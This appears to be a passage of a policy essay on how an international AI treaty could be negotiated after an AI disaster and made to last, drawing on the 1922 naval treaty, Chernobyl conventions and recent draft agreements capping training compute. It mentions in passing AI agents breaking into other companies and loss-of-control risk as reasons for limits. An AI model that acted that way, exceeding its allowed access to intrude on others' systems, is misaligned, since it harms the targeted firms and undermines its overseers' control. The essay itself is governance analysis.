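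Amodei gave a more general reason for caution before that break-in. In a statement quoted in *Preparing for a warning shot*, he said much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent danger and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules" that might work. By September he was calling for slower development.

Waiting for calm also has drawbacks. Governments had nearly three years after Fukushima to think before Switzerland made its proposal, which still produced no legal duty. Governments are seldom willing to sign when there is time to draft carefully, and this is the best argument for writing the text before a shock and signing it afterwards. Early drafting also lets critics challenge the text while there is still time to change it. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that deciding on a response in advance can help counteract panic and self-interest later.

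### How far AI could advance during talks

Delay matters more when the thing under negotiation changes quickly. Battleships took years to build, so the negotiators of 1921 could list them by name, whereas the leading AI models change within months.

One measure of this is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. (Some versions require success 80 per cent of the time.) The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over m months. The table applies this to the interwar intervals, with 16 hours, or two working days, as an assumed starting point:

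| Interwar interval | Months | Growth in task length | Task length at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding's announcement to signature | 7 | About 3 times | 54 hours, a little over a working week |
| Borah's resolution to signature | 14 | About 11 times | 181 hours, about a working month |
| Armistice to signature | 39 | About 860 times | 13,800 hours, about seven working years |

These figures extrapolate a trend whose latest values are uncertain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model that can work eleven times as long is not necessarily eleven times as dangerous, because the danger also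 depends on what the model tends to do, who can use it and what safeguards are in place.

A small error in the doubling time matters much more over 39 months than over 7. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, which changed METR's doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If the doubling time is within 10 per cent of four months, the time horizon grows 3.0 to 3.8 times over 7 months, but about 470 to 1,800 times over 39 months. METR's own change of test, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had a larger effect. It cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over 39 months from about 150 times to about 530.

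Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) reports that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR found that in October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Naam finds that task length on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would still grow about 29-fold in 39 months.

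A definition based on what models can do at the start of three-year talks would therefore probably be useless by the end. Seven-month talks are more manageable, if the definition leaves some room for models to improve. Fast progress could also help negotiators by bringing the next shock sooner.

### What fits into a window of weeks

The half-life formula gives a rough idea of how much a window has room for. Suppose attention to an AI disaster halves every 3 weeks and peaks at 16 times the level at which politicians stop acting. The window then lasts 3 × log₂(16) = 12 weeks. Nobody has measured either number for AI, but there are precedents for how long each step takes:

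| Step | Precedent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a text when both sides know the drafts | Test ban talks in Moscow, 1963 | 10 days to initialling, 3 weeks to signature |
| Order experts to start drafting | IAEA board after Chernobyl, 1986 | 25 days |
| Write one government's plan from scratch | Acheson's committee, 1946 | 10 weeks |
| Examine one cooperative company | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks |
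| Turn guidelines into two draft conventions | IAEA experts, 1986 | About 12 weeks |
| Negotiate from a finished proposal | Washington conference, 1921–22 | About 12 weeks |
| Convene a conference | Washington conference, 1921 | 4 months |
| Ratify | Washington treaty, 1922–23 | 18 months |

Each of the first six steps takes about 12 weeks or less, but most of them would use nearly the whole window. Convening a conference and negotiating took about 30 weeks in 1921 and 1922, even with a proposal ready on the first day.

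The formula also gives the peak attention needed to keep a window open for t weeks. If attention has a half-life of h weeks, it has to peak at 2^(t/h) times the threshold. With a half-life of 3 weeks, a 30-week process needs a peak about 1,000 times the threshold. If the forum already exists and only the 12-week negotiation remains, the peak has to be 16 times the threshold. If both sides already know the text and need only 3 weeks, twice the threshold is enough. In this example, every 3 weeks of work that governments finish beforehand halves the peak they need. If attention faded more slowly in later weeks, the required peaks would be lower, but preparation would still help.

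Governments do not have to finish everything while attention is high. The Chernobyl conventions took 22 weeks, and the IAEA board's decision in the fourth week to order drafts probably helped keep the negotiations going. The most valuable result of the first few weeks may be a commitment that is awkward to abandon, such as a conference date or a drafting mandate with a deadline.

Ratification takes too long to fit within a short political window, so an AI agreement should be written to take effect quickly, as the hotline agreement and the nuclear notification convention did. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month ratification like that of the Washington treaty.

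### What to finish beforehand

Governments are slow to agree on definitions because they know they will have to abide by them. In 1986 they did not agree on what "radiological safety significance" meant, and an AI agreement would have to define which incidents are serious enough to report. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants listed agreed thresholds for escalation among their priorities. Chatham House wants draft treaties to include "red lines" that specify unacceptable risks.

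Verification probably needs the most time, because some of it depends on equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible future in which countries respond to a warning shot by restricting the size of new training runs, and each needs a way to check that the others comply. Chatham House mentions chips that report how their owners use them, but these chips do not yet exist at scale. Even in a crisis, countries could not install them in data centres around the world within 12 weeks. Human inspection is also slow. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which was only one company and had invited it in.

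Researchers have already written a comprehensive draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes commentary and leaves much of the detail to annexes, an approach it compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the IAEA. Such a draft saves time, but officials would have to argue over it, preferably in private, before anyone could know what their governments would accept.

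They would also need somewhere to meet. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body has the job of coordinating responses to AI incidents. The new dialogue between the United States and China partly fills that gap for those two countries. Chatham House proposes giving the international network of AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. It also recommends private channels between decision-makers, because large meetings that work by consensus are too slow for an emergency.

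Governments can name their negotiators long before an agreement is ready to sign. Britain's Robert Craigie had about seven years' experience by the time of the London naval treaty. In all three American cases that gabsherm describes, the laws came out of relationships inside government, which suggests that an outside group with a good draft still needs an official willing to use it.

### A narrow deal first?

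The quick agreements after Chernobyl and the missile crisis were all narrow, so a narrow AI agreement is the most likely to be concluded within a short window. A duty to report serious incidents is the obvious candidate. Governments could add stronger obligations later, as they did for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts in harmful emissions, and the Montreal Protocol introduced them two years later.

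*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues against copying this order, on the grounds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear while AI development is fast and exponential. It suggests a two-stage agreement with restrictions already in force during the first stage, which would end once governments had specified how prepared the world must be before development continues.

Restrictions of this kind would slow or stop the growth shown in the table while governments talked, but they require the hardest concessions first. A government willing to sign a freeze has already accepted much of what a comprehensive treaty would require, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems close to that. A freeze would also need verification from its first day, so it depends on preparation even more than a reporting duty does.

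The main argument against starting small is that a narrow deal may use up the political will for a broader one. The best example is the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, after which governments took another 33 years to adopt a complete ban. The national safety assessments after Fukushima may have had a similar effect.

Other narrow deals did not have this effect. The two superpowers signed the partial test ban 46 days after the hotline agreement, and the Washington treaty did not prevent the same naval powers from limiting cruisers in 1930. Holding out for a complete test ban in 1963 might not have produced one, because the superpowers disagreed over inspections.

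A narrow deal may weaken demand for a broader one if it removes the harm that people can see. The hotline did nothing about fallout, so the demand for a test ban remained. The test ban dealt with much of the visible harm but left the arms race in place.

An AI agreement could make the same trade. A treaty could sensibly require every laboratory to train its frontier models without live internet access, as OpenAI now does. But if agents then stopped breaking into other companies, much of the pressure for limits on training might disappear, even as the models became more capable. Incident reports would keep up the pressure by continuing to provide evidence of the problem.

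Those who expect a broader agreement to be possible later should therefore prefer to start with reporting, provided that the reports become public. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for alerting each other, but it may inform only officials and not voters. If a broader agreement seems unlikely, there is more reason to start with the security rule, since it would prevent some harm even if no further agreement followed.

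## How can an agreement outlast the attention that produced it?

An agreement is more likely to outlast public attention if it continues without a new decision and if leaving it is slow and costly. The Washington treaty partly met these conditions, and it held for thirteen years. But it created no staff or inspectors, and any one member could end it for all five. Recent drafts of AI agreements try to close these gaps. But AI training methods improve so quickly that an unchanged limit allows more capable models every year, a problem that was much milder for battleships.

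### The clauses of the 1922 treaty

The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, bound the five powers until 31 December 1936. If none of them gave notice by the end of 1934, it would continue until two years after one did. No power could leave earlier, although a power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. This minimum term helped the limits stay in force through bad years. The Geneva talks failed in 1927 and opponents of the ratio controlled Japan's navy by 1933, but neither event released any power from the limits on capital ships.

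The drawback of the fixed date was that every navy knew years ahead when it could build freely again. Japan timed many of its new ships for 1937. The London treaty would lapse on the same date, as Time magazine reported when Japan gave notice.

The notice period gave the other governments two years to respond while the limits still applied. The treaty also required all the powers to meet within a year of any notice. This clause led to the London conference of December 1935, but the powers did not all agree there.

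If any one power gave notice to withdraw, the treaty ended for all five. This made leaving less attractive to Japan, because the United States and Britain would regain the right to fortify their Pacific islands, which they had given up in the bargain over Japan's fleet. It also meant that the other four could not keep the old limits among themselves without negotiating a new treaty.

The parties could amend the Washington Naval Treaty only by mutual agreement, so the United States could block a new ratio indefinitely. Any power could request a conference if new circumstances affected its security. The United States also had to arrange one on technical developments after eight years. That conference was due in August 1931, but by then the three largest navies had already agreed on new limits in London. Giving notice to terminate the treaty was the strongest step Japan could lawfully take alone.

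### No inspectors

Each power promised to tell the others which capital ships and aircraft carriers it was replacing, when it began and finished the new ones, and how large they were. No international body checked these reports. They were probably good enough for counting battleships, which are hard to hide, but a ship's weight is harder to judge from outside. The treaty defined standard displacement as a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. But the navy that built a ship also measured it, and some Japanese cruisers reportedly weighed far more than Japan had declared. A government that suspected cheating could protest or ask for a conference, but it could not demand to see the ship.

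Without an inspection body, the treaty also had less political support. Peters and Hogwood found that governments tend to maintain or rebuild the organisations they set up during a surge of interest, but the naval powers had set up none. Between conferences, the treaty depended on a few diplomats and on governments that still found it useful.

### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied the same problem in American domestic policy. He examined reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, welfare and government purchasing, among others, to find out why some last. Most did not last in their original form, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008). Sometimes the original law stayed in force while later policies defeated its purpose, a process Patashnik calls smothering.

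Airline deregulation did last. The government abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had defended the old rules. The airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new ones appeared. Airlines also invested in routes that suited the new rules, so they would have lost money if the old rules had returned. Patashnik concludes that a reform is safest when it breaks up the alliance behind the old policy and creates its own supporters.

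A 1988 Medicare reform required elderly Americans to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, and their protests led to its repeal, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's summary of Patashnik's work.

An AI limit would have more in common with the Medicare reform than with airline deregulation. Companies would bear the costs at once, while the main benefit would be disasters that didn't happen. Deregulation also created its own defenders by letting new businesses into the market, whereas a limit on training would close a market. Patashnik (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommends asking in advance whether a policy will strengthen its supporters or its opponents. Many AI proposals give more attention to what to limit and how to check it than to who would defend the limit ten years later.

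The naval treaties fit this account fairly well, because the shipbuilding lobby shrank in Britain and the United States while Japan's naval staff stayed in place. No foreign government could have abolished that staff, which is one reason Patashnik's advice is harder to follow in a treaty than in a domestic law.

### Who would defend an AI limit?

The most obvious way to protect an agreement after attention fades is to set up a permanent institution. After the 2008 crisis, governments replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board, which Chatham House says is still central to financial monitoring almost twenty years later. Banking regulators also made some of the new rules automatic. A large bank whose score passes a set threshold faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, whether or not politicians are still interested.

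Companies might defend a limit too. If governments banned larger training runs but let companies keep using existing models, the owners of the best models would have a commercial reason to support the rule, because it would protect them from better ones. But protecting the lead of a few firms could make the rule unpopular with everyone else. Those firms may also have built data centres for the larger runs that the rule would ban.

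Investments help preserve a rule only if they would lose value without it, as the airlines' new routes would have. A data centre fitted out for inspectors would not help, because it would work just as well after the inspectors had left.

### What the AI drafts propose

The fullest published draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Its writers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a substitute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* starts from a similar limit and concentrates on how it should end. The table compares both with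 the naval treaty:

| | Washington treaty (1922) | MIRI draft (2025) | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Named capital ships, tonnage and gun size | No training above 10^24 operations, and approval needed above 10^22 | A cap on training computation, with the level left open |
| Duration | To the end of 1936, then until two years after notice | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
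| Review | Conference on technical change after eight years | Conference every three years, and faster technical changes in between | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap |
| Verification | Members notify one another | Monitored chips and on-site inspections | Left to other proposals |
| Exit | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for all | Twelve months' notice, and the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

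The MIRI limit is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about three times the permitted computation. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be too slow for a banned training run. Inspectors could also make up to 20 visits a year to suspicious sites in each country.

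Unlike the naval powers, the members would have a permanent technical body, with a director-general, specialist divisions and a budget. The United States and China would supervise it through a council in which each had a veto. The council would adopt the budget by consensus, so a government that had lost interest could hold up funding without leaving the agreement. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, from the ban on large training runs. Even if each exemption were sensible, together they could make the limit much weaker without many voters noticing.

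### How hard should it be to leave?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, required six months' notice. It would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, much faster than the Washington treaty, which waited for all five signatories. But this means the treaty could be in force without binding any country that trains frontier models.

All three AI proposals include a condition from nuclear treaties that lets a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its interests. In the MIRI and 2023 drafts, the country that wants to leave decides whether such events have occurred. The United States invoked such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The condition may make a government explain its decision, but it has not stopped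 a government determined to leave.

The notice periods differ because they address different risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* addresses the risk that a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members should be able to leave in the same time. The paper would not recommend a withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier development had joined, partly because it considers the Washington treaty relatively successful.

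MIRI's researchers worry more about a country that leaves. During the twelve months, it would have to hand over or disable, under supervision, its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack the facilities. The draft acknowledges that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms of past treaties.

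These penalties would be least credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, so few governments would expect either to bomb the other's data centres. A government planning to leave could also refuse to surrender its chips. The MIRI researchers mention a more physical lock-in, in which chips work only while several countries keep approving them. A country that left would then automatically lose the use of its chips, but manufacturers would first have to develop secure locks and fit them.

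An agreement that is hard to leave may also discourage governments from signing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a member with too little freedom to leave may break the agreement instead. A short term is easier to accept, but opponents would know when to lobby, and companies that expect the limit to expire can prepare for that date, much as Japan's navy did.

### A fixed limit and improving methods

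A limit of 10^24 operations is easy to state and fairly easy to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen to a third each year. If g is the yearly improvement, a fixed limit is worth g^t times as much after t years. With g = 3, the figures are:

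| Years after the start | What 10^24 operations would be worth in today's terms | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Largest unmonitored cluster needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 times as much | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 chips |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 of a chip |
| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 of a chip |
| 8 | 6,561 times | 1.5 × 10^20 | 0.002 of a chip |

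Under a fixed limit, a model that today needs 100 times the permitted computation would become legal to train in a little over four years, so the naval treaty's eight-year wait for a technical conference would be far too long.

Lowering the limit each year solves that problem but makes checking harder. Inspectors would have to monitor individual H100 chips after about two and a half years, and eventually ordinary computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that monitoring ordinary computers is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

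For this reason, their draft also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. When the naval powers left cruiser numbers free, competition moved to cruisers, and a limit on chips alone could similarly move it to research. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, training within a fixed limit would be only 7.6 times as effective after five years, and inspectors would not have to start monitoring individual chips for nearly seven years. But a research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, and the limit would last only as long as the ban. The MIRI researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose using interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find violations.

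The factor of 3 is a historical average, and progress might slow by itself if researchers had less computing power for experiments. It might also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Even so, a cap on computation without effective limits on research seems likely to work for a few years at most, much less than the decades MIRI thinks may be necessary.

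### Who may change the limit?

Allowing officials to revise a limit can keep it up to date, but they could also loosen it once the public stops watching. The MIRI draft deals with this by making permanent changes difficult. In an emergency, the director-general can change a threshold at once, but the old threshold returns after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve the change.

Giving each government a veto over changes protects the limit when only one of them wants to weaken it. The veto doesn't help if both do, which is the more likely danger if attention fades in both countries. Deadlock wouldn't preserve the original level of safety, because a fixed numerical limit becomes more permissive every year and either government could block the necessary tightening.

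The two governments could get around this by agreeing on the tightening in advance. The threshold could fall by a set factor every year unless both voted to stop it, so that doing nothing would keep the limit's effect roughly constant. The Washington treaty similarly included tables showing, year by year, which old ships each navy would scrap and replace. A schedule for AI would be less reliable, because nobody knows how quickly training methods will improve. The technical body could correct the schedule by testing new models, which the MIRI draft already allows for.

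The other difficulty is deciding when a limit is no longer needed. None of the treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* lists specific conditions that would end the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. The paper proposes that a new organisation work out such conditions during the first five years, covering loss of control, misuse and harm to society. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. An extension would therefore need a new decision when the original shock may be five years old. Under the naval treaty, the limits stayed in force if no one acted, which is a safer rule once the public has lost interest.

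The paper also considers relaxing the limit after a period without AI incidents, but calls such a period weak evidence that further development would be safe. This test is particularly poor for an agreement that follows a shock. A successful limit might prevent incidents, and attention would fade without them, so the limit could end because it was working.
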